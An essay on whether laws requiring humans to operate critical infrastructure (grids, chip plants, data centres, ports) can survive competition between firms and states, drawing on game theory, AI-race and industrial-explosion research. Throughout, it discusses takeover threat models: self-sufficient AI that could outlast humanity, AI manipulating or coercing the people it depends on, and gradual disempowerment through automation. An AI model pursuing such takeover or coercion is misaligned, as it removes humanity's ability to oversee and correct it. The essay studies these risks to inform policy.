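# Enforcing rules that keep humans in critical infrastructure when firms and states compete

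## What a human-operation mandate is and why its enforcement is in doubt

A human-operation mandate is a legal rule that requires a person to hold a given post, or perform a given step, in running a machine or plant. Aviation, shipping and the power grid have had such rules for decades. Some writers on AI risk now propose using them to keep people performing physical steps that are essential to power grids, chip plants, data centres, ports and transport, so that no AI system could run the world's infrastructure alone. It is disputed whether any government could enforce such a rule when firms and rival states gain by ignoring it.

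### A control room that stops

Operators in the control room of a regional power grid watch the load on the lines, order power stations up or down, and decide what to switch when equipment fails. If the utility has built the system so that no line goes back into service until an operator confirms the command, that confirmation is a human chokepoint, meaning a physical step in critical infrastructure that cannot proceed unless a person does it or permits it. If the staff walk out, automatic protection will go on disconnecting faulty lines, but nothing will reconnect them, and eventually the network will stop. In a data hall, the chokepoint can be a simple repair, because a failed power supply or a leaking cooling pipe stays that way until a technician arrives with a spare.

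A data hall needs technicians because robots are not yet good enough at the work, so no law has to protect the job. In a control room, software could send the commands itself, and only the system's design or a rule prevents it. A mandate therefore starts to matter when the person is no longer technically necessary. Removing the person also becomes profitable at that point, which is why much of the doubt about enforcement arises.

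North America already has a mandate roughly like this. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and one of them, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. The certified person is the qualifying operator, whose presence or action legally satisfies the mandate. The evidence of compliance that NERC lists consists of records of positions, names, certificates and work schedules, along with logs. These records show who was on shift, but not whether that person could understand, refuse or stop what the software was doing. Someone who meets the legal definition without that ability is a nominal operator. Presence is also hard to define, because a grid control room is already a form of teleoperation (control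 or supervision of a machine by a person somewhere else), with operators moving switches many miles away.

### Why anyone would want to keep the dependence

The argument depends on a concept from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. Today's AI systems cannot do this.

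A post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, argues that until AI systems can maintain the infrastructure they run on without people, an AI that killed everyone would also be shutting itself down. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on a few firms in different parts of the world and on engineers' knowledge, much of it unwritten. An AI could try to learn all this work first, but people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice bad motives. The post concedes that this dependence would not restrain a system with no long-term goals, which might not care whether it survived.

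In Cotra's account, AI's self-sufficiency depends on which tasks people have handed over to it as well as on what it can do. In her example, AI is capable of maintaining power plants but humans still do it. If the humans died, the AI might struggle to build the robots to replace them in time. A human-operation mandate would aim to preserve this gap between capability and deployment. Cotra doesn't expect the gap to last long. Within the AI industry, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years. She also warns that AI systems might take over while still relying on people for physical work, whom they could manipulate or coerce. A mandate therefore offers some protection against extinction but less against loss of control.

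How urgent this is depends on how soon AI becomes self-sufficient, and forecasts differ widely. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 exchange between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

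Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today chiefly because their software is poor, which AI progress would fix. Lee points to hands, batteries and above all repair, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week can't replace a worker who lasts thirty years. He notes that the sidewalk delivery robots he reported on six years earlier worked well then but still are not everywhere. He also doubts that machines could pick up the unwritten knowledge inside a chip plant, since even human newcomers with only textbooks might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI firms are short of chips, so there is a lot of money in training systems on those tasks.

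If Lee's dates are right, most chokepoints will keep their human operators for a generation without a mandate. If Cotra's are right, a legislature would need a working mandate by the mid-2030s, and probably sooner, because removing people from a plant is easier than putting them back. I think the difficulty of putting people back matters more than whose dates are right.

The number of people matters as well as their presence. Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of humans, though she says she does not know and would like someone to map the whole production chain and count. If the figure fell to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced people would be enough to sustain it. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a human for the rest. Firms could do this and still meet a mandate for one person per site, even as the total number of workers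 fell towards the range Cotra considers dangerous.

### What the law requires now

Legislators wrote the existing mandates to protect safety or jobs, without considering AI takeover. The training rules for grid operators go back to the blackout of 14 August 2003. *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), a federal notice reprinted by Justia, quotes the investigators' finding that poor training contributed to the failure to declare an emergency before events began to move "at a speed beyond human control". That finding supports requiring competent staff, but it could be used to argue for removing them if software came to handle such emergencies better.

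The other motive for these mandates is protecting jobs. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, surveyed American "human-in-the-loop" laws, which require a human to take some part in automated decisions. She found that unions and labour advocates treat them as protection against job loss, alongside the aims of catching machine errors and keeping public trust. The enacted laws she cites cover health care, criminal justice and the public sector. Virginia, for instance, requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Her example from critical infrastructure is a bill rather than an enacted law.

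A legal survey published by Mondaq (2026) found that, as of August 2026, no US state utility commission had specifically addressed utilities' operational use of AI. Federal reliability standards still bind a generator that uses AI, but the survey treats it as an open question whether an AI-driven decision that breaches a standard carries the same exposure to penalties as a human one. In Arizona, a commissioner opened an inquiry on 24 March 2026 into AI in the daily operation of energy and water systems, though the inquiry imposes no staffing duty (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) published highlights of a workshop on the subject on 27 October.

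Montana's Right to Compute Act is the law most likely to mislead, because its short title, as listed in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), still refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". A legal article on Mondaq cites it under a similar name. The bill once had a similar requirement. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone running critical infrastructure with AI to be able to disable the system and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to run a yearly test of a plan for operating without it.

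Legislators removed that provision. The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The section does not require deployers to be able to shut the AI down or to keep a person in any role.

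Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) may even hinder a future mandate. When state or local restrictions on the private use of computing infringe rights to property and expression, the act requires them to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The first draft listed returning infrastructure to human control among the qualifying interests, but the final text replaced that entry with developing a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a county that wanted staff in a data hall could still argue its case, though without the listed interest that best supported it.

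California twice came closer to a real mandate, both times through the efforts of State Senator Jerry McNerney. One of the two attempts, SB 833, would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve each action before the system carried it out (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The bill covered only state agencies and let them switch to periodic review wherever prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", which is where a machine works too fast for people to keep up. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025), and an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026.

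McNerney's second bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would have required the state's utility regulator to set standards for human review at electricity and gas companies, with enough staff to make the review meaningful. It was moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats AI safety components in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, and requires those who deploy them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that they had been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the duty is to oversee the AI, and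 a utility could meet it without keeping any step that would fail if the overseer were absent.

### Two games

Suppose two governments have each promised to keep human operators in their ports and power stations. Each can comply or defect, meaning break, evade or withdraw from a rule that others still follow. Whether the promise survives depends on how each government ranks the outcomes. Two simple games from game theory show the main possibilities, with higher numbers marking better outcomes.

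| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 each | 5 each |
| One defects alone | defector 4, complier 1 | defector 4, complier 1 |
| Both defect | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Both sides therefore defect and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both complied. In the assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), each side does better by complying if the other complies, because it gets 5 instead of 4, but it still does better by defecting if the other defects. Mutual compliance and mutual defection are therefore both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

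The prisoner's dilemma turns into the other game if a government expects enough harm from anybody fully automating critical infrastructure. Call that expected harm *d*, measured in the same units as the table, and suppose it is subtracted from every outcome in which at least one side defects. Mutual compliance is still worth 3, but a lone defector now gets 4 − *d*, so a government with a compliant partner does better by complying too once *d* is greater than 1. If *d* = 2, and 2 is then added to every number (which changes nobody's choice), the left-hand column becomes identical to the right-hand one.

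Fear of automation is not enough by itself. If a government thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, complying is the better bet only when *p* is greater than 1/*d*. At *d* = 2 it needs to be more than 50% sure of the other side, and at *d* = 1.25 more than 80%. Hence the importance of verification, the means by which an inspector or a rival state establishes that a rule is being followed. And each government has its own *d*. If one puts it at 3 and the other at 0.5, the second will defect, and the first, seeing this coming, will defect as well. (The sum assumes that a second defector adds nothing to the harm. If it added more than 1, complying would be best even against a defector, and the rule would need no enforcement.)

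The literature on AI races divides along this line, though it concerns the speed of AI development, not staffing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Defeat by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI comes later, and this delay in effect shrinks *d*. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the danger of superintelligence to be large enough to make the race a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the view of those who favour racing, then argues that racing is not in a state's own interest. It also cautions that only the order of such payoffs is meaningful, which is true of the table above as well.

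There is also a case in which neither side faces a dilemma, because both expect to do better without a mandate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always act safely earn 59 each over the whole race. Two who always act unsafely earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint caution is the better policy only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. A government that puts the risk of full automation below its own equivalent of that figure will expect to lose from a human-operation mandate that binds both sides. It would still prefer a mandate that bound only its rival, since in a single round of the game a player acting unsafely earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

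A single firm has little reason to consider the danger. A port operator that replaces its crane drivers keeps the savings but bears only a tiny fraction of any harm to the world, so its *d* is close to zero even in a country whose government is alarmed. How much a firm can gain depends on whether its industry is exposed to competition from producers the mandate does not bind or sheltered from it.

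There are three views on whether a human-operation mandate can be enforced. The first is that competition will remove the rule. Firms exposed to competition will lobby against it or escape through regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity or its legal registration to a place with looser rules, and states will not hold back while rivals automate. The second is that the rule can hold, because much infrastructure is sheltered from competition and because states that take the danger seriously can check each other's compliance or form a trade club that shares a standard and penalises imports from outside it. The third is that the rule will stay in force only formally, because firms will employ the required operators but those operators will simply follow the AI's instructions.

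## The case that competition will remove the humans

People who expect competition to defeat a human-operation mandate think the rule will fail even if no one opposes it on principle, because each manager or minister who keeps a person in place can see a rival gaining by doing without one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts with the broader question of why economies and governments serve people in the first place.

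### Why institutions have needed people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also steer them without trying to, because an economy needs workers and customers and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on educated workers has a reason to pay for schools, and some members of a human police force might refuse an order. They think this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. The closest case they offer is the rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and can take less notice of its citizens.

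Competition then replaces the labour on which this influence rests. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that lets AI decide, because the AI works faster and never tires. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a person takes years. The law widens the gap, since an employer must pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage and provide safe conditions for a worker, but has almost no comparable duties for a machine. Kulveit and colleagues add that, before the machines are ready, firms will stop training people for jobs they expect to automate and young people will stop choosing those jobs. A legislature that requires a certified operator in every control room still can't make people train for the job.

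States face the same pressure. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation falls behind one that hands more of this work to AI. For this point, Kulveit and colleagues draw on MacInnes and colleagues (2024), political scientists who study how competition between states shapes their internal structure. MacInnes and colleagues hold that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Firms that profit from automation can also spend the proceeds on lobbying, so a parliament debating whether to keep a staffing rule would hear from richer firms and from workers whose bargaining power keeps shrinking.

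Kulveit and colleagues list rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, but give two reasons to expect such rules to be stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more a company gains by getting around it. And if only some countries accept that loss, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They still think stopgaps could give people time to develop something more durable.

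The paper argues from incentives and supports the argument with historical examples, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape policy and opinion. It does not measure whether firms that kept human oversight lost their markets as a result.

### Firms that automate because their partners have

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, calls the industrial version of this process a production web. In a 2023 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch and Stuart Russell describe pressure on companies to work faster by automating internally and to close deals faster by favoring companies that have already automated.

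Under the second pressure, a human step that puts a firm at little disadvantage today could put it at a large one later, even if the step itself stays the same. Suppose a shipping line uses software that books berths in seconds. The line will favour a terminal whose software confirms in seconds over one where a shift supervisor approves each booking. Once the terminal has automated its bookings, the haulage firm that still has a dispatcher becomes the slow partner, and so on along the supply chain. Each firm removes the person who is holding up its customers, even though none of them wants to be rid of people in general.

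In the end the automated companies supply one another and no longer need people as workers or buyers. Critch and Russell say such companies would then have no commercial incentive to protect human well-being. The result resembles Cotra's self-sufficient AI, except that it arises through ordinary contracts, without any AI system having to plan a takeover. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in this way and die out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The figure is a personal judgement, and the production web is a scenario. Critch and Russell also say that regulatory foresight and coordination could prevent it. If a rule slowed every terminal on a coast equally, no terminal would lose business to its neighbours by obeying it.

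Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar dependence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, once AI-managed operations set the pace, managers need more AI to keep up, and each attempt to oversee it shows again that people are too slow. Workers lose the skills they would need to take over. Eventually nobody can switch the systems off without losing their livelihood, much as nobody can switch off a power grid today. Armed forces become dependent too, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

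The loss of skills is the part of this account most damaging to a human-operation mandate. A government might suspend its staffing rule to match a rival or get through a bad year, expecting to restore it soon. Ten years later, few people would be left who could run the plant. A state that defects only as a precaution may therefore be unable to return to human operation.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, put part of this into equations. They model an institution's costs as the sum of human review, AI work and delay, and assume that competition pushes managers to minimise the total. The delay term is useful because it shows how removing a person can cut costs even when the person's wage is trivial. Otherwise the model mostly restates its assumptions. Its central theorem is that people stay in charge if AI systems never gain authority over irreversible decisions,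 critical resources or their own expansion. This assumes that the limits hold, which is the matter in dispute.

### From robot factories to national advantage

The pressure on states depends on how much a state gains by fully automating physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimate this gain in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages.

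In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and advising on each movement. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms through better organisation. Office workers who move into manual jobs could double the total again. Davidson and Hadshar put the overall one-off gain at about tenfold. In the second stage, robots and other machines do the physical work themselves, including building more robots and factories. In the third, very small machines assemble almost anything.

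A mandate that keeps people performing physical steps does not affect the first stage, because people are still doing the work. A cautious state could therefore get most of the tenfold gain without breaking its own rule. It would give up the second stage, in which growth drives further growth.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of that second stage in two ways:

- In 2022, American manufacturers added value worth roughly half of the physical capital they used. If all of that output went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Skilled AI management might shorten this by a factor of two to four, while construction times would lengthen it somewhat, so they settle on a year or less.
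- A robot that worked day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories stretches this to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one.

They therefore give an initial doubling time of about a year in the main text, but conclude with a more cautious "a few years" in the appendix. The latest doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. They expect growth to speed up because products usually become cheaper as firms make more of them. Using rates of improvement from industries such as chemicals and energy, they conclude that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They base the upper limit on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and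 rat populations in about six weeks, so the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

The second-stage estimates assume abundant AI that can control a robot as well as a person controls their own body. They also assume that shortages of raw materials will not halt growth, because past shortages have never done so for long. Davidson and Hadshar point out that some type of machine or building might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. They also say that people may choose not to automate fully, and a mandate would be one way to make that choice.

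Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar number from standard data on American industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode with Binder, presents this as holding even under heavy regulation and discusses why competition would make a choice to grow slowly unstable. Grilo (2026), in a repost with the same title, objected that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair to both estimates, because they calculate how fast automated factories could reproduce given machines that nobody has yet built.

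### How a permissive state could outgrow a cautious one

Simple arithmetic shows why these figures would worry a government. In this example, two states start with equal economies and both get the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour. For simplicity, the example assumes that the cautious state keeps people in its physical work and then stops growing, while the permissive state automates fully.

| Permissive state's doubling time | Its lead after 5 years | Its lead after 10 years |
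|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 times larger | about 1,000 times larger |
| 3 years | about 3 times larger | about 10 times larger |
| 6 years | about 1.8 times larger | about 3 times larger |

The table holds each doubling time constant. If the growth rate instead doubled after every three doublings, which is within the range Davidson and Hadshar give, a state with an initial doubling time of one year would be 512 times larger in a little over five years, while a state that started with a doubling time of three years would take nearly sixteen years to grow that much.

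For the same reason, delay sets a state back further. If two economies grow at 3% a year, the one that starts two years late is about 6% behind, but if output doubles every year, it is a quarter the size of the other. A government that waited to see whether full automation was safe would lose far more than it would have by waiting as long with earlier technologies.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, extends the argument to military power. They discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the whole world, and why twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. They also ask whether authoritarian regimes have a structural advantage, so that one might be first to industrialise with advanced AI even if a rival built it first. A government that can override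 unions and planning objections could drop a staffing rule faster than one that has to win a vote.

Those who doubt that one country can outgrow the rest usually point out that others copy its technology, as Japan and later China did in the twentieth century. But copying would not preserve a mandate to keep humans, because a cautious state that copied a design for an unstaffed factory would have to abandon its own rule to run one. Trade offers more protection, because no country makes everything it needs. The permissive state might depend on chip-making tools or minerals from states that still kept the rule, and those states could refuse to sell, though this would hurt them too.

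One large defector may be enough to defeat the mandate's purpose. If AI became self-sufficient in a single country, it could run there without people, even if everyone else kept their ports staffed.

AI 2027, a narrative forecast that several researchers published in 2025, includes special economic zones for robots, where a state relaxes rules that apply in the rest of the country. A government could use such zones to exempt only the districts where companies are building new capacity and leave its mandate in force everywhere else. Existing plants would keep their operators while nearly all the growth happened in the exempt zones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations. He thinks physical infrastructure then becomes the main limit on what AI can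 do in the world, which would put a rule that slowed its construction under the most pressure. The scenario can show how a mandate might lose its effect while staying in force, but not how probable that is.

### What the last operator is worth

So far, automation has mostly been observed in office work. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. That technicians, lineworkers and crane mechanics will be replaced too is an inference, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots will replace them.

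Even if they do follow, the estimates above compare an economy in which people do the physical work with one in which they do none. For a mandate limited to chokepoints, the relevant comparison is between an economy that has automated 99% of its physical work and one that has automated all of it. A tenfold gain or an annual doubling doesn't show how much the last 1% adds. If the required operators are a small part of a plant's costs and the machines rarely have to wait for them, a state could keep them for years and hardly notice. How much individual firms would save by removing them varies by industry.

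Believers in the competitive argument can reasonably reply that a rule requiring human operators becomes a greater burden as industry grows. Davidson and Hadshar say physical capital multiplies so slowly today partly because it needs human operators. Suppose a country requires one operator at each of 100,000 critical sites, and its industry doubles every year by adding sites of the same size. It would need 3.2 million operators after five years and more than 100 million after ten. It could not train that many, so a rule that had almost no effect at first would now limit growth. The regulator could let each operator cover more sites, but then the number of operators per unit of output would halve every year.

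The strength of this reply depends on the doubling time. If industry doubled every six years, as the stock of robots recently has, the same country would need about 320,000 operators after a decade. Most governments could manage that. The dispute about whether competition will remove the last humans is therefore largely about how fast physical industry will grow, and nobody has direct evidence on that.

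Competition also requires that rivals see the gain soon enough to act on it. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the sceptical side accepts that AI would be transformative but points out that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. If that happened again, a minister would not see a neighbouring country's economy pull ahead within one term of office. An accident at an unstaffed plant might be easier to notice than an extra percentage point of growth. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people act on what they expect, so investors move their money and firms cut staff training well before the gains show up in national statistics.

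### Whether rivals fear the same outcome

The state-level argument also assumes that each government wants full automation for itself and fears only that others will get it first. A government that fears full automation anywhere, including at home, faces something closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fear would restrain governments. They cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and think officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues are also sceptical of a voluntary halt to AI development, because armed forces want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side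 would suspect the other of continuing in secret. These objections apply less well to staffing rules, since an army gains very little from an unstaffed substation.

Kulveit and colleagues give a stronger reason why shared fear might not help. In their account, control passes to machines gradually, with no single moment of transfer. Removing one operator from one substation doesn't endanger humanity, and neither does removing the next, so a government can fear the eventual outcome and still approve every step towards it. A mandate could help with this problem because it sets a specific rule, and a regulator can see when someone breaks it. But the rule would have to apply early in this process, when the harm from breaking it was still hard to demonstrate and the operator still looked like an unnecessary expense.

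Some rulers may also want to remove the human operators. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if the state can control them, don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do. A government that had faced a strike in its grid control rooms might think automation would make it more secure, whatever it thought about the risk of extinction.

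One part of *Superintelligence Strategy* counts against the outgrowing argument. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would sabotage a state that openly bid for dominance through AI, with measures ranging from cyberattacks on its AI projects to strikes on its data centres. If they are right, a permissive state could not count on five undisturbed years of doubling. However, their proposal concerns AI projects, and a saboteur would have to disable far more targets to stop an industrial build-out spread over thousands of factories.

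Finally, competition eliminates firms more reliably than it eliminates states. A terminal that loses its customers closes, whereas a country whose economy grows more slowly than its neighbour's becomes relatively poor but keeps its territory and laws. It can keep its operators too, unless the neighbour can coerce it. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons prevent Washington from dictating Russian policy. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are hidden or by making missile defence work. If they are right, a cautious state's staffing rules could depend on whether its deterrent survived. Otherwise, caution would leave a nuclear power relatively poor, which its government might accept if it feared the alternative enough.

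## The case that human-operation mandates can hold

Timothy B. Lee, who expects self-sufficient AI to take decades if it comes at all, also thinks people can simply choose not to give AI control of critical systems. Replying to readers of Understanding AI in 2023, he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed that people "avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure", and thought this a better use of effort than trying to prevent hostile AI from being created. He acknowledged that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do it.

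Lee made the proposal more concrete in a 2023 essay, part of which he reprinted in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024). He argued that computers running power plants and pipelines should have no direct connection to the internet, and cited Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, who wants safety-critical systems to run on a separate network controlled by workers on site. Only the requirement for on-site workers amounts to a human-operation mandate. With a separate network alone, a utility could keep out intruders and still replace its control-room staff with an AI model running on a server inside the plant.

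Lee adds that these precautions also protect against terrorists and foreign governments, whether or not the attackers use AI. In December 2015 hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, and the outage would have lasted longer in a country that no longer had such crews.

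In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a government gains one point by defecting, whether its rival complies or not. If keeping staff on site also brings that government a benefit *s* greater than 1, complying is the better choice whatever the rival does. Fear of a worldwide catastrophe gave a government reason to comply only if it was fairly sure its rival would too, but a government that benefits enough at home would comply without needing to inspect its rival. However, while protection from hackers might be a large enough benefit to justify a few people per substation, it wouldn't outweigh the gains from an economy that doubled every year.

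Lee also thinks staying in control is easier than pessimists suppose. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he points out that governments and large companies already hold the essential resources and won't want to give up their power. In the 2023 discussion he noted that anyone building a large factory usually needs a permit, and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive. A government could use the same permits to enforce a staffing rule at home. But the argument works better against a rogue AI than against the firms that worry Kulveit and colleagues, which get their permits honestly and then ask to run their plants with fewer people.

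### Rules whose breach is easy to see

One of Lee's readers wanted to ban robots dexterous enough to do the physical work that only people can do now, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another suggested a milder rule that would require an on-site operator to control any repair robot and forbid control over the internet. One person could run up to ten robots, which would keep the business viable.

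One writer argued that firms and states would gain from breaking a human-operation mandate, so it could work worldwide only if violations were easy to detect. Inspectors can't readily tell whether a robot has a wireless internet connection, but they can more easily tell whether it has human-level dexterity. The writer conceded that banning dexterous robots would have a huge economic cost, but thought it might be worth bearing.

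The exchange exposes a trade-off between cost and ease of checking, since the cheaper rule is hard to check. Its cost would also rise, because the number of trained operators would limit the number of repair robots. A requirement to staff particular sites falls between the two proposals, since an inspector can count the people in a control room but will find it harder to establish what they control.

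Another reader objected that Lee's own proposal would sacrifice a great deal of productivity, and that aligning AI with human wishes would be cheaper. The size of the sacrifice depends on what the remaining people slow down. In an exchange with Cotra on self-sufficient AI, Lee asked whether chip plants would run dramatically faster without people. If they wouldn't, he doubted that removing the staff would be hugely profitable. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more plants. On that view, a mandate sacrifices little productivity at a plant that already has its staff, and much more where a company wants to open ten new ones.

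### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The competitive argument depends on rivals automating quickly. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and will spread most slowly where errors do serious harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since nobody can foresee everything a complicated model will do outside testing. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own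 tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information a real prediction would not have had.

Regulation often enforces these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite US supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, and note credible complaints that existing rules are already too onerous. Governments can also add limits after something goes wrong. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

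If this pattern holds for grids and ports, no country will pull ahead by removing the operators from its control rooms, and a mandate will face little pressure for years. But the evidence is indirect. It concerns decisions about people, mostly made with older methods, and the essay does not propose a staffing rule. A regulator that demands proof of safety also stops objecting once a company supplies it, whereas a human-operation mandate would have to hold even after the machine had passed its tests. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, which supports the argument about speed, but Waymo now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

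### Restraint in a state's own interest

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives a reason why states might hold back even then. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that if humanity lost control to AI, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China. A ruler who believed this would see the danger even without a treaty. Aguirre wants China and the United States each to decide independently against building superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement with verification to assure each that the other isn't cheating.

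Aguirre cites supersoldiers as a precedent. Armies probably could breed cloned or genetically engineered troops, but they have not, and nobody had to stop them. He admits that the record of preventing major powers from acquiring a technology they strongly want is poor, so he puts the domestic decision first. The supersoldier precedent is weaker than it looks because armies gave up very little by abstaining, since a cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up.

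Aguirre's limits apply to computing power. A government can check compliance through the handful of companies that make the specialised chips, but there is no comparable bottleneck for control-room staff. The motive he describes applies better to infrastructure than his enforcement method does. A government that fears losing its country to machines has a reason to keep its own people operating critical systems. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, a government that trusts the machines and distrusts the people has a reason to replace them. Aguirre's case therefore depends on rulers accepting that advanced AI takes power from whoever deploys it.

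In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre argues that people would lose little by waiting, because AI tools under human control could deliver nearly everything they want and the benefits of stronger AI would still be available later. He also draws on modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, who find that wages rise with productivity as firms automate more parts of each job, then collapse once firms automate too much. A finance minister who depended on income tax could favour stopping short of that point even without a view on extinction risk.

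### Two pilots in the cockpit

Aviation offers the longest test of such a rule in a highly competitive industry. US airlines must fly with at least two pilots, and European rules set the same minimum for jet airliners. On long flights, airlines carry three or four because pilots have to rest.

Manufacturers want to cut that number. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, so a long flight would need only two. Airbus and Dassault proposed the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific to get the A350 approved for such flights from 2025. The next step would be to have a single pilot for the entire flight. By 2022 more than 40 countries had asked the United Nations' aviation agency to help prepare for operations with one pilot at the controls.

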